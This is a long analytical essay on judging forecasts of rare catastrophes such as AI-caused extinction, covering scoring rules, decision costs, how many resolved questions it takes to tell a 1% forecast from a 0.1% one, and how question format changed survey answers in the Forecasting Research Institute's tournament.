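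Merkle and Steyvers recommend choosing the relative cost of a false alarm first, then the scoring rule. On a scale where the costs of a false alarm and a miss add up to 1, the choice of rule has little effect on the rankings when the cost of a false alarm is between 0.2 and 0.8, but it can have a large effect at more extreme costs. The $5 billion safeguard has a relative cost of 0.005, well below 0.2.

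### When spending comes in degrees

Governments and companies can usually choose how much to spend as well as whether to spend, so the harm from a wrong forecast depends on how quickly extra spending stops helping.

Suppose that averting a share x of the loss costs Kx²/2, so that each additional bit of protection costs more than the last. Someone who believes p faces a total expected cost of

pL(1 − x) + Kx²/2,

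which is lowest at x = pL/K. Someone who believes q chooses x = qL/K instead, and the extra expected cost is

L²(p − q)²/(2K).

This is the Brier score's expected excess loss multiplied by a constant. With L at $1 trillion and K at $100 billion, the 1% forecaster spends $500 million to avert a tenth of the loss, and the 0.1% forecaster spends $5 million to avert a hundredth of it. Whichever forecaster is wrong, the mistake costs $405 million in expectation.

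Spending may instead have exponentially diminishing returns, so that spending s leaves a risk of p·e^(−s/k). Each additional k dollars then removes about 63% of whatever risk remains. The total expected cost is

pL·e^(−s/k) + s.

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = k ln(pL/k), which leaves an expected loss of exactly k. Someone who believes q spends k ln(qL/k), and the expected loss that remains is k(p/q). Subtracting the lowest possible total from this person's total gives

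k(p/q) + k ln(qL/k) − k − k ln(pL/k)

= k[p/q − ln(p/q) − 1],

which is k times the Itakura–Saito loss. The table shows the result for L at $1 trillion and k at $1 billion, in billions of dollars.

| True probability | Forecast | Spending | Expected loss that remains | Total | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2.3 | 1.0 | 3.3 | |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | |
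| 0.1% | 1% | 2.3 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Underestimating the risk costs more than overestimating it. Someone who estimates 0.1% when the truth is 1% forgoes all of the first dollars of spending, which do the most good. The opposite error wastes at most $2.3 billion.

The match with the Itakura–Saito loss holds only while both forecasts are high enough to justify some spending, which here means 0.1% or more. Someone who forecasts 0.01% or zero also spends nothing, so either forecast costs the same $6.7 billion. The Itakura–Saito loss for a forecast of zero is infinite, but the loss from a real decision is limited because the worst choice is to do nothing.

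*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses the same exponential form. Jones assumes that AI poses a single risk of extinction, about ten years away, and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He values an American life at $10 million, the figure US agencies use, and gives no weight to future generations in his main calculation. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until the risk arrives if the risk is 1%, and 8.3% if it is 0.5%.

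For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in 2020 in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In simulations that varied the assumptions and drew the risk from between 0 and 2%, the best share of GDP to spend averaged above 8%. He acknowledges that some scenarios justify no spending, mainly those that combine low risk with ineffective measures.

Under his main assumptions, the formula gives positive spending only when the risk is above about 0.24%. A 1% forecast would therefore justify spending nearly a sixth of GDP, and a 0.1% forecast would justify spending nothing. If society valued survival ten times as highly, perhaps because it counted future generations, the cut-off would fall to about 0.024%. Both forecasts would then justify spending, but the amount would still differ, from 15.8% of GDP at 0.1% to about 40% at 1%.

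### The risk thresholds people have set

In some industries, regulators have already set numerical limits on risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator calls a risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

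A forecast of extinction by 2100 can be converted to the same units by spreading the risk evenly over the 74 years that remain.

| Limit | 1% by 2100 | 0.1% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear, unacceptable: 1 in 10,000 a year | 1.4 times the limit | About a seventh of the limit |
| UK nuclear, broadly acceptable: 1 in a million a year | 136 times the limit | 14 times the limit |
| US aviation: 1 in a billion an hour | 15 times the limit | 1.5 times the limit |

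A 1% risk is unacceptable by the nuclear standard, while a 0.1% risk falls between the two limits. Both are too high by the aviation standard. If anything, these standards are too lenient for AI, because a crash or a reactor accident leaves nearly everyone alive, and a society might reasonably demand a much lower limit for an event that could kill a large share of humanity.

AI developers mostly don't use probabilities this way. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that these thresholds are largely qualitative. It gives the example of "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon, a phrase that identifies the right worry but is too vague to enforce consistently. A company following such a rule acts the same whether it estimates the risk at 1% or 0.1%, though the difference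 could affect how strict a threshold it chooses in the first place.

Abaluck proposes having an outside agency run AI forecasting models with access to each laboratory's code and research notes. The models would estimate the probability of specified disasters, such as an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people within a year of a model's release. If an estimate rose high enough, development would pause until it fell again. He says that a risk of extinction above 10% within the next year would demand immediate action, a threshold that doesn't require distinguishing 1% from 0.1%. He leaves the lower thresholds to later work, but says that even a modest existential risk could justify a shutdown.

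Growiec and Prettner derive the threshold by asking how much risk of immediate extinction a planner acting for all of humanity would accept in return for much faster economic growth from AI. The answer depends mostly on risk aversion, which in their model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The table assumes that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and that the planner discounts the future at 3% a year.

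| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

The 1% and 0.1% forecasts lead to different advice only at a risk aversion of 1.5, where Growiec and Prettner's table and formulas put the acceptable risk at 0.28% (their text prints 0.0028%). At 1 or below, the planner would go ahead on either forecast, and at 2 would refuse on either. Growiec and Prettner prefer levels above 1, citing studies of how individuals behave, but they warn that nobody knows whether such studies reveal anything about humanity's attitude to extinction. Raising risk aversion from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of about 40,000, so a tenfold improvement in the forecast would settle much less than agreement on how risk-averse to be.

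### Where to put the asymmetry

Failing to prepare for a catastrophe is usually worse than preparing for one that never comes. Parulekar and Liu build this into their adjustable loss, because an underestimate can hide a real failure. Karger and colleagues respond to such proposals by arguing that policymakers should make the adjustment themselves.

Their reply is right about one way of skewing a score. Imagine a tournament that multiplies the Brier penalty by ten whenever the event happens. A forecaster who believes p now has an expected penalty of

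10p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

and her best report has odds ten times higher than her true belief. If she believes 0.1% she should report 0.99%, and if she believes 1% she should report 9.2%. A policymaker who takes the 0.99% at face value will buy the $5 billion safeguard against a 0.1% risk and waste $4 billion in expectation. Her 0.5% threshold already treats a missed catastrophe as 199 times as bad as a needless purchase, so the skewed score has counted the same concern twice. A policymaker who knew the multiplier could divide the odds by ten, but only if every forecaster had worked out the best response exactly.

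Proper rules that put more weight on low thresholds don't cause this problem, because honest reports still score best on average. In the spending example, underspending cost almost five times as much as overspending, which is a reason to treat errors in the two directions unequally. Such an asymmetric score reflects the consequences of errors for a particular kind of decision. It is compatible with the principle that forecasters report their beliefs and policymakers decide.

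It is still difficult to choose weights for somebody else's decision. At a true probability of 0.3%, the Itakura–Saito loss favours the 1% forecast over the 0.1% forecast. But someone deciding whether to buy the $5 billion safeguard would do better with the 0.1% forecast, because the safeguard isn't worth buying. If the safeguard cost $2 billion, she would do better with the 1% forecast. An organisation that hires forecasters on their Itakura–Saito scores will tend to hire people who exaggerate the risk. If its leaders then add their own margin of caution, they will count the asymmetry twice, even though every score was proper.

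Weighting low thresholds makes sense when the evaluator knows roughly what the forecasts are for. When readers will use the forecasts for different purposes, it seems better to report scores under several weightings. Merkle and Steyvers recommend plotting results across a whole set of scoring rules.

### Losses of different sizes

The calculations so far assign the catastrophe a single loss, L. Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, and several co-authors criticised forecasting tournaments in 2022 partly because extreme events vary in size. According to Tetlock and colleagues, they called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" and recommended extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest events in a series. Taleb and his co-authors want a survival function, which gives the probability that a loss will exceed each possible size. A yes-or-no forecast supplies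 one point on that curve.

The size of the disaster can matter as much as a tenfold difference in the forecast. Suppose the question is whether a disaster will cost at least $1 trillion, and the probability of a loss above any larger sum x falls in proportion to x^(−a). This is a common model for losses with "fat tails", in which a few very large losses account for much of the total. If a is greater than 1, the average loss from a disaster that reaches $1 trillion is a/(a − 1) trillion dollars. When a is 2, the average is $2 trillion, and the lowest forecast that justifies the $5 billion safeguard falls from 0.5% to 0.25%. When a is 1.1, the average is $11 trillion and that minimum is about 0.045%, so both forecasters should buy. When a is 1 or less, the average is infinite and any positive forecast justifies the purchase. The world's population and wealth limit real losses, but the limit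 is high enough that the average still depends heavily on a.

Tetlock and colleagues accept much of this. They suggest asking forecasters for whole probability distributions to describe the extremes, and scoring those distributions with rules suited to the decision-maker. They also concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect training to help less as events become rarer. But they say their programme never aimed to measure extreme risks, and that neither side knows how rare events must be before training stops helping.

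They then argue that the two programmes address different questions. Better forecasters can catch more real threats for the same number of false alarms, while Taleb's argument concerns how many false alarms a society should tolerate. In their illustration, a superforecaster who wants to catch half of all real threats will raise false alarms in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for an ordinary forecaster. To catch 99% of real threats, the figures are 90% and 96%. Forecasting skill therefore helps much less in this illustration when people want to miss almost no threats.

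The rarity of real threats matters too. If a superforecaster catches half the real threats and raises false alarms over 16% of the rest, about 3% of her alarms will be correct when one threat in a hundred is real, and about 0.3% when one in a thousand is. Whether the alarms are worth responding to depends, again, on what a response costs.

Tetlock and colleagues' best argument is that precaution requires probabilities. Taleb and his co-authors grant that some claims about risk are frivolous, and they limit their advice to risks that can spread through a whole system. Tetlock and colleagues ask how improbable a worst-case story would have to be before even Taleb's side would ignore it. Without an answer, anyone with a frightening story about genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could block the technology. An infinite average loss leads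 to the same problem, because it would justify any safeguard against any story with a probability above zero.

That argument supports using probabilities, but it doesn't show that a single yes-or-no probability is enough. The objection about size is weaker for human extinction, because the number of deaths is fixed and people disagree only about how to value them. It is stronger for the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of a catastrophe, which covers everything from the death of 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, to the death of everyone. Two people could both give such a catastrophe a 1% probability and still disagree tenfold about the probability of extinction. Asking them for the death toll at each probability, as Karger and colleagues suggest, would reveal the difference.

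## How many resolved forecasts it takes to tell 1% from 0.1%

When a decision depends on whether a risk is 1% or 0.1%, the natural way to choose between two forecasters is to compare their records. In the simplest case, both forecasters answer the same independent yes-or-no questions, and one always says 1% while the other always says 0.1%. We assume for now that one of them is exactly right.

Each question that resolves "no" favours the 0.1% forecaster by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009 to 1. These ratios multiply, so the number of event-free questions that gives odds of 20 to 1 is

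n = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) = 2.996/0.00905 ≈ 331.

One event favours the 1% forecaster by ten to one, which cancels the evidence from about 254 non-events. If one of the 331 questions resolves "yes", the odds in favour of 0.1% are about 2 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. Even if 0.1% is right, at least one event in 331 questions has a 28% chance of occurring. The table shows how often a record of a given length would produce 20-to-1 evidence for whichever forecaster is right.

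| Questions | Events that favour 0.1% by 20 to 1 | Events that favour 1% by 20 to 1 | Chance of such evidence if 0.1% is right | Chance if 1% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Impossible | 2 or more | 0% | 26% |
| 331 | 0 | 3 or more | 72% | 64% |
| 700 | 0 or 1 | 5 or more | 84% | 83% |
| 1,100 | 0 to 3 | 6 or more | 97% | 96% |

It takes about 1,100 questions to have a 95% chance of a clear answer, whichever forecaster is right. A hundred questions can never clearly show that the 0.1% forecaster is right, because even if none of the events happens, the odds favor that forecaster by only 2.5 to 1.

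Detecting skill takes fewer resolved forecasts on ordinary questions than on questions with tiny probabilities. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, the programme that identified the first superforecasters, writes in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that it takes on the order of 100 questions to tell accurate forecasters from lucky ones. That may be too few. The simulation in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* compared a perfect forecaster with others who made random errors, on questions whose true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in accuracy, a standard significance test detected the difference less than half the time.

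The noisiest forecaster in that simulation had random errors of about 1 on the log-odds scale and scored 0.08 per question worse than the perfect forecaster under the log score. Someone who says 0.1% when the true probability is 1% is off by 2.3 in log-odds but scores only 0.014 per question worse, so the evidence builds up nearly six times more slowly even though the error is more than twice as large.

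### Changing the scoring rule

A different scoring rule doesn't shorten the wait. When both forecasts are constant, a rule contributes only two numbers: d₁, the gap between the forecasters' penalties if the event happens, and d₀, the gap if it does not. After N questions with k events, the difference between their average penalties is

d₀ + (k/N)(d₁ − d₀).

Serafini and colleagues point out that the outcomes enter this formula only through the number of events. Switching to another proper scoring rule changes d₀ and d₁, and therefore the break-even rate, but it cannot extract more information from the same count.

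If five of 1,000 questions resolve "yes", the observed rate of 0.5% falls between the break-even rates of the Brier and log scores, so the 0.1% forecast gets the better Brier score and the 1% forecast gets the better log score. The likelihood ratio, which doesn't depend on the scoring rule, favours 1% by about 12 to 1.

### Earthquakes at one in a thousand

Serafini and colleagues calculated how often a record of forecasts would show which of two forecasters is better. In their example, one forecaster gives each of 10,000 areas a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and the other gives each a third of that, about 0.033%. For every possible number of earthquakes, they calculated an exact confidence interval for the true rate, which is the range of rates that the count does not rule out. They converted this into an interval for the difference between the forecasters' expected scores and declared a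 winner only if the whole interval lay on one side of zero.

The 0.1% forecaster is declared the winner only if there are at least 13 earthquakes under the Brier score, or at least 12 under the log score. Under both scores, the 0.033% forecaster is declared the winner if there are no earthquakes or only one. The table also covers the parimutuel gambling score, an improper rule that earthquake contests have used, with each forecaster betting against a reference model that gives a probability of 0.5%.

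| True rate | Score | No verdict | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Brier | 79% | 21% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | Log | 70% | 30% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | Gambling | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| 0.033% | Brier | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| 0.033% | Log | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| 0.033% | Gambling | 1% | 99% | 0% |

With 10,000 cases, the proper scoring rules fail to settle a threefold disagreement 70% to 85% of the time, though they almost never favor the wrong forecaster. When the true rate is 0.1%, the log score settles the disagreement more often than the Brier score, but only because its break-even rate is lower, so a count of exactly 12 earthquakes is enough to decide between the forecasters.

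The gambling score's 99% success in the last row doesn't show skill, because the score never picks the 0.1% forecaster, even when 0.1% is correct. Under a proper rule, the break-even rate always lies between the two forecasts. With this reference model, the gambling score's break-even rate is about 0.16%, which is above both, so more data would make it favour the wrong forecaster more reliably. When two forecasters bet directly against each other, the gambling score is proper and ranks them the same way as the Brier score. But Serafini and colleagues report that seismologists have used it where it is improper, and that it was one of three scores used to set the weights in a new seismic hazard model for Italy.

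The confidence-interval test reaches a verdict less often than the 20-to-1 standard because it does not assume that either forecaster is right. Someone who knew that the earthquake rate was either 0.1% or 0.033% would get 20-to-1 evidence for the true rate 67% of the time if it was 0.1% and 57% of the time if it was 0.033%. Nobody judging forecasts of AI disasters can know that one of two round numbers is correct, so the stricter confidence-interval test seems fairer. For forecasts of 1% and 0.1%, it requires about 670 event-free questions to reach a verdict under the Brier score and about 940 under the log score, compared with 331 under the 20-to-1 standard.

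Serafini and colleagues recommend doing this kind of calculation before seeing any outcomes, to check whether the expected amount of data could distinguish between the forecasts. Organisers of forecasting tournaments could do the same for rare-event questions.

### Forecasts that vary between questions

Scoring rules weigh the evidence differently only when the forecasts vary from question to question. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities q₁ and q₂. Compared with the event not happening, its happening changes the gap between their total Brier scores by 2(q₁ − q₂) and the gap between their total log scores by the difference in their log-odds. Under the Brier score, an event therefore counts ten times as much when the forecasts are 10% and 1% as when they are 1% and 0.1% (0.18 against 0.018), while under the log score it counts almost equally in both cases (2.40 against 2.31).

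Serafini and colleagues also simulated this situation. They treated the probabilities in a published five-year forecast for 8,993 map cells in Italy as the truth, then compared that forecast with copies in which every probability was multiplied by the same number. The expected Brier score was better for a copy 1,000 times too low than for one four times too high, while the expected log score was better for the copy four times too high. They also found that the usual confidence intervals, which assume that score differences follow a bell curve, are unreliable for the Brier score here because the distribution of differences has two separate peaks.

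Real forecasts for the same cells show how slowly evidence accumulates. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) compared five models that predicted the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in each cell over the next seven days. Each model made nearly 50 million forecasts, issued on 5,514 days. But the seven-day periods overlap, so the same earthquake was counted several times, and the 1,834 earthquakes in the scoring represent only about 262 separate ones.

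The LM model had the best quadratic score, the equivalent of the Brier score for counts. An ensemble of three models, including LM, had the best score under a rule related to the log score, which Brehmer and colleagues prefer for earthquakes because it emphasises low decision thresholds. Under that rule, their test found no significant difference at the 5% level between LM and three of the four other models, including the ensemble. LM issued the highest forecasts, so it generally did worst in quiet weeks and often did best in weeks with earthquakes. Its ranking depended on a small share of the data.

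Forecasts of the whole distribution of possible losses, which Taleb and his co-authors wanted, are even harder to check. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2019 proof that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong behaviour in its far tail, and shows that using several rules together doesn't help. A forecaster can badly misjudge the largest disasters and still have an expected score almost as good as the best possible. The paper proposes checking whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as forecast, and by as much. Those checks need outcomes above the threshold, and catastrophe forecasts lack them.

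### Questions that share a cause

The calculations so far assume that questions are independent. Serafini and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false even for earthquakes, which cluster in time and space. Brehmer and colleagues used a test that allows for correlation between scores on nearby days, but it typically needs thousands of scored days.

AI risks are likely to be linked more closely. A cyberattack, an engineered pandemic and a loss of control over AI systems are different disasters, but each becomes more likely if models become very capable before their safeguards improve. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), which studies repeated answers from language models, uses a standard formula for how many independent cases n linked ones are worth:

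n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to the statistician Kish in 1965. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.01, 331 questions are worth about 77, and no number of questions is worth more than 100. For events with a 1% probability, this correlation means only that once one event has happened, the probability of any other is about 2%.

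Stronger links between questions make it even harder to tell the two forecasts apart. Suppose 331 possible disasters can happen only in a "bad year", when some dangerous capability spreads, and each has a 10% chance of happening in such a year. One forecaster thinks the chance of a bad year is 10% and the other thinks it is 1%, so they give each disaster a probability of 1% and 0.1% respectively. A year with no disasters then favours the lower forecast by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1, whereas 331 independent questions would have favoured it by 20 to 1. It would take more than 31 such years to reach 20 to 1.

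In a bad year, about 33 of the disasters will happen. If the log scores are added up as though the questions were independent, they will favour the 1% forecaster by more than 10³¹ to 1. The correct ratio is 10 to 1, because the forecasters disagreed only about whether the year would be bad. They could avoid this error by revising their probabilities after each disaster, but not if they had to answer all the questions at the start of the year.

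### Long horizons and scarce questions

Forecasts of AI catastrophe often run to 2050 or 2100, so most will not resolve for decades. Splitting a long question into shorter ones doesn't produce more evidence. If one forecaster spreads a 1% risk by 2100 over the 74 remaining years and another does the same with 0.1%, each year without a catastrophe favours the lower forecast by a likelihood ratio of about 1.0001 to 1. After all 74 years, the ratio is 1.009 to 1, the same as for the single question.

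The alternative is to test forecasters on hundreds of other rare events that resolve soon, but question writers tend to avoid these. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about real events over a few months. They had planned to discard questions with a forecast below 2% or above 98% as trivial, but kept them because there were so few. Of all the questions, 121 were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 61 were about Iran's nuclear programme. They checked that the questions within a topic covered different events, but those events can still depend on the same negotiations.

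Automation may solve the shortage of questions, but wrongly recorded answers, which can already distort a log score, then become a bigger problem. When a human forecaster checked 100 of the questions, one that the system had marked "yes" should have been "no". One error is too few to estimate the rate well, but if 1% were typical, a longer record of 0.1% risks would strengthen the case for the forecaster who wrongly said 1%.

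### A record that only survivors can read

Nobody would survive human extinction to record it, so forecasts of extinction can only ever be recorded as resolving "no". Some researchers infer that humanity's survival so far is at most weak evidence of safety. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the risk of disasters that leave no observers.

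Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake. In his model, a supervolcano may erupt before each generation, and each eruption has a known chance of ending all life. Suppose that chance is 10% and the geological record shows one eruption in 1,000 generations. That record is about 844 times more likely if the eruption rate is 0.1% per generation than if it is 1%. The chance of surviving that eruption is 90% in either case, so it cancels out of the ratio.

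Life would last 1,000 generations with a probability of about 90% at the lower eruption rate and 37% at the higher one, so survival is about 2.5 times more likely at the lower rate. The case for an adjustment leaves out this evidence by considering only the worlds where life survived. That cuts the ratio from 844 to about 343, which makes the past look like weaker evidence of safety. Counting survival as evidence brings the ratio back to 844. Thomas argues that Earth's inhabitants should count it, as a Martian watching from a safe distance would.

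One participant in the discussion of *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* concedes that the selection effect is a weak argument about asteroids and supervolcanoes, but defends a version of it for new kinds of disaster. The participant argues that observers who had lived with much higher risks would see a past much like ours. That is true of observers who survived, but high risks make it less likely that anyone survives.

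Thomas seems to be right, so survival is evidence for the lower forecast. For AI, though, that evidence is very weak, since even surviving to 2100 would barely help distinguish 0.1% from 1%.

Scoring gives forecasters a bad incentive on questions about human extinction. The log score penalizes every forecast above zero if humanity survives, and nobody would be left to penalize low forecasts if it didn't. A forecaster who cares only about scores that someone will read does best by saying zero, whatever she believes. Any proper scoring rule has the same weakness, because it reliably rewards honest forecasts only when both outcomes can be scored. Questions about the death of 10% of humanity mostly avoid this problem, since there would probably be survivors to record the answer.

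## The tiny probabilities people state, and how the question's format changes them

The XPT, a forecasting tournament held from June to October 2022, had to reward other things than correct forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the reward. It had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a post by the Forecasting Research Institute and Bridget Williams. They estimated the chances that AI, nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other causes would wipe out humanity, or kill at least 10% of people within a five-year period, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a selection of 45 questions about nearer developments.

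Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the design in a podcast interview, *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first answered alone. They then discussed and revised their forecasts in teams of either superforecasters or experts. Next, the organisers merged the superforecaster and expert teams and asked for another revision. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words in total.

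Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. For questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, the institute set money aside for bonuses based on a proper scoring rule. A bonus payable in 2100 would motivate few people today, so on the long-run questions participants gave their own estimates without payment and earned money separately for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The tournament's main published figures are the unpaid estimates.

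The experts were volunteers willing to spend four months on the subject, and Karger calls them a convenience sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out before the end.

### The gap between experts and superforecasters

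By the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The table compares this gap with others from the tournament. For the questions on AI and nuclear war, "experts" means specialists in that field.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in percentage points | Ratio | Log-odds distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
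| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 | 5.3 |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.07 | 37 | 3.6 |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| Nuclear war causes extinction by 2100 | 0.07% | 0.5% | 0.43 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| Anything causes extinction by 2100 | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Anything kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 9% | 20% | 11 | 2.2 | 0.9 |

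Over longer time horizons, the two groups' disagreement about AI grows in percentage points but shrinks as a ratio. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, in percentage points, the groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. But the ratio between their extinction forecasts is almost the same for both causes.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the probability of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, or one in 25,000. Karger takes this as a sign that experts do not exaggerate every danger, and that the two groups agree where the historical record supplies a rate. Individuals disagreed much more than the medians did. Among superforecasters who did not answer zero, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest.

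Whether the months of discussion narrowed the gap between the groups also depends on the measure. In their first, private answers, the superforecasters' median was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%. The gap later fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the Brier score's excess loss fell by 77%, but the log-odds distance fell only from 2.54 to 2.09. Karger says that someone who cares only about ratios should conclude that the groups didn't converge much. Both medians fell, so the superforecasters moved away from the experts' initial median, and the gap narrowed only because the experts' median fell further. Because so many experts dropped out, the change is hard to interpret even in percentage points.

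### One sample, two answers

Alongside the tournament, the institute asked 912 college graduates, most of them from the UK and the US, for the same probabilities in percentages. It recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. Both figures lie between the superforecasters' and the experts', and Karger at first wondered what the tournament had added to an online poll.

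The institute then went back to these people with a different form of the question. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including these three:

- a coin landing tails, 1 in 2
- dying from lightning at some point in one's life, 1 in 300,000
- a random newborn becoming a US president, 1 in 10 million

When respondents had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance", the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The latter is 600,000 times lower than the earlier AI median. Someone who believed both AI figures would think extinction from AI more likely than rolling three sixes with three dice, but also only a third as likely as a given baby growing up to be president.

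The tournament's superforecasters and experts agreed on 1 in 25,000 for natural causes alone, while the public's second answer for all causes together was 600 times lower. Either the professionals were far too high on the one question where they had a record to work from, or the new format pushed the public much too low. The public's lower answer is therefore not necessarily more accurate than their first, even though they had just seen what small probabilities look like.

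### Why the answers moved

One explanation is that the percentages people usually see, such as election forecasts, exam results and discounts, nearly all lie between 1% and 99%. Someone who wants to say "extremely unlikely, but possible" therefore picks a number near the bottom of that range. People see "1 in X" mostly in lotteries and freak accidents, where X is large. A commenter on the institute's announcement observed that 0.1% feels like a low estimate and one in a thousand feels like a high one, although the two are equal.

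The percentage scale cannot be the whole explanation. When the institute asked the public for the probability of extinction from AI by 2030, also in percentages, the median was 0.001%. People could evidently write several decimal places when the deadline was close enough to make the event seem absurd.

Rounding is part of the explanation. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey of Americans about extinction from AI by 2100, the median answer was near 15%, but the most common answer was about 1% (Rethink Priorities, 2024). People who answered 1% could mean anything from 2% down to one in a billion. But ordinary rounding would turn one in 30 million into zero, so someone who believes that but answers 1% or 2% must also be reluctant to say zero.

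*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), the best-known evidence on rounding, took hundreds of thousands of forecasts from a geopolitical tournament, rounded them to coarser categories and measured how much accuracy they lost. Vague categories lost real information, and the result did not depend on extreme probabilities. The study therefore supports careful distinctions among ordinary probabilities, but it doesn't show that anyone's 0.3% differs meaningfully from their 0.1%. Rounding away such a difference would barely change the Brier score in any case. Rounding to whole percentages adds at most 0.000025 to the expected penalty, even though it turns 0.4% into zero.

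*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* summarises a long line of research in which people overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. One reason it cites is an "end-of-scale effect". Someone who believes a probability is 0.1% but is careless in putting a number on it can easily say 2% but cannot say −2%. Such errors are mostly upward, so they raise a group's mean and, if enough people make them, its median.

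Showing people a known risk also changes their estimates, because they use it as a reference point. In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from each of about 40 causes. They told some people that car accidents killed about 50,000 a year, and told others that electrocution killed about 1,000. The people given the electrocution figure gave lower estimates for the other causes. The study also found that people overestimated rare causes such as botulism and tornadoes and underestimated common ones such as diabetes.

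The layout of the response scale can have a similar effect. Slovic and the law professor John Monahan reported in 1995 that people judging how likely psychiatric patients were to harm someone gave lower probabilities when the scale had more room at the low end. They concluded that people did not hold consistent probabilities in their minds. If that is right, people may have no settled figure that a better question could elicit.

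Another experiment with the institute's public sample fits this account. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list of examples, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger says these people may be badly calibrated, or may be trying to communicate that the risk is very low. In the second case, "1 in 30 million" means roughly "rarer than most things on your list", and a list with a different lowest number would have produced a different answer.

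The original experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed several things at once. Respondents in the second round had a new answer format, a list of examples and a chance to reconsider an earlier answer, and they may have taken the request as a hint that the earlier answer was too high. One reader of the announcement proposed a cleaner test. Half the respondents would see rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and the other half would see common events written as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a die roll. If the first group gave lower answers, the examples would be responsible, and if the second group gave lower answers, the format would be responsible.

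### Whether experts would move too

The institute had not tried the second format on superforecasters or experts when Karger gave his interview. An employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected it to have a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had considered views about the risks and superforecasters are used to moving between percentages and odds. The forecasts give this some support. Both groups used very small percentages when they thought the evidence called for them, such as 0.004% for natural extinction, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million.

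A reader replied that the odds format changed the public's estimates nearly a millionfold, so even a much smaller effect on forecasters could matter. Suppose the format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000. The superforecasters would then be at about 1 in 260,000 and the experts at about 1 in 330,000, and the gap between them would have disappeared. The two groups would also agree if the superforecasters' estimates stayed the same and the experts' fell only a sixth as far as the public's did on a logarithmic scale.

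Experts may also rely on other people's numbers. The briefing on AI risk that participants received listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. The experts' median was 6% before any discussion and 3% at the end, both close to that figure. This doesn't prove that the briefing anchored them, because the earlier estimates came largely from people who had read the same arguments. The superforecasters also saw the list, and they ended up eight times lower than the experts.

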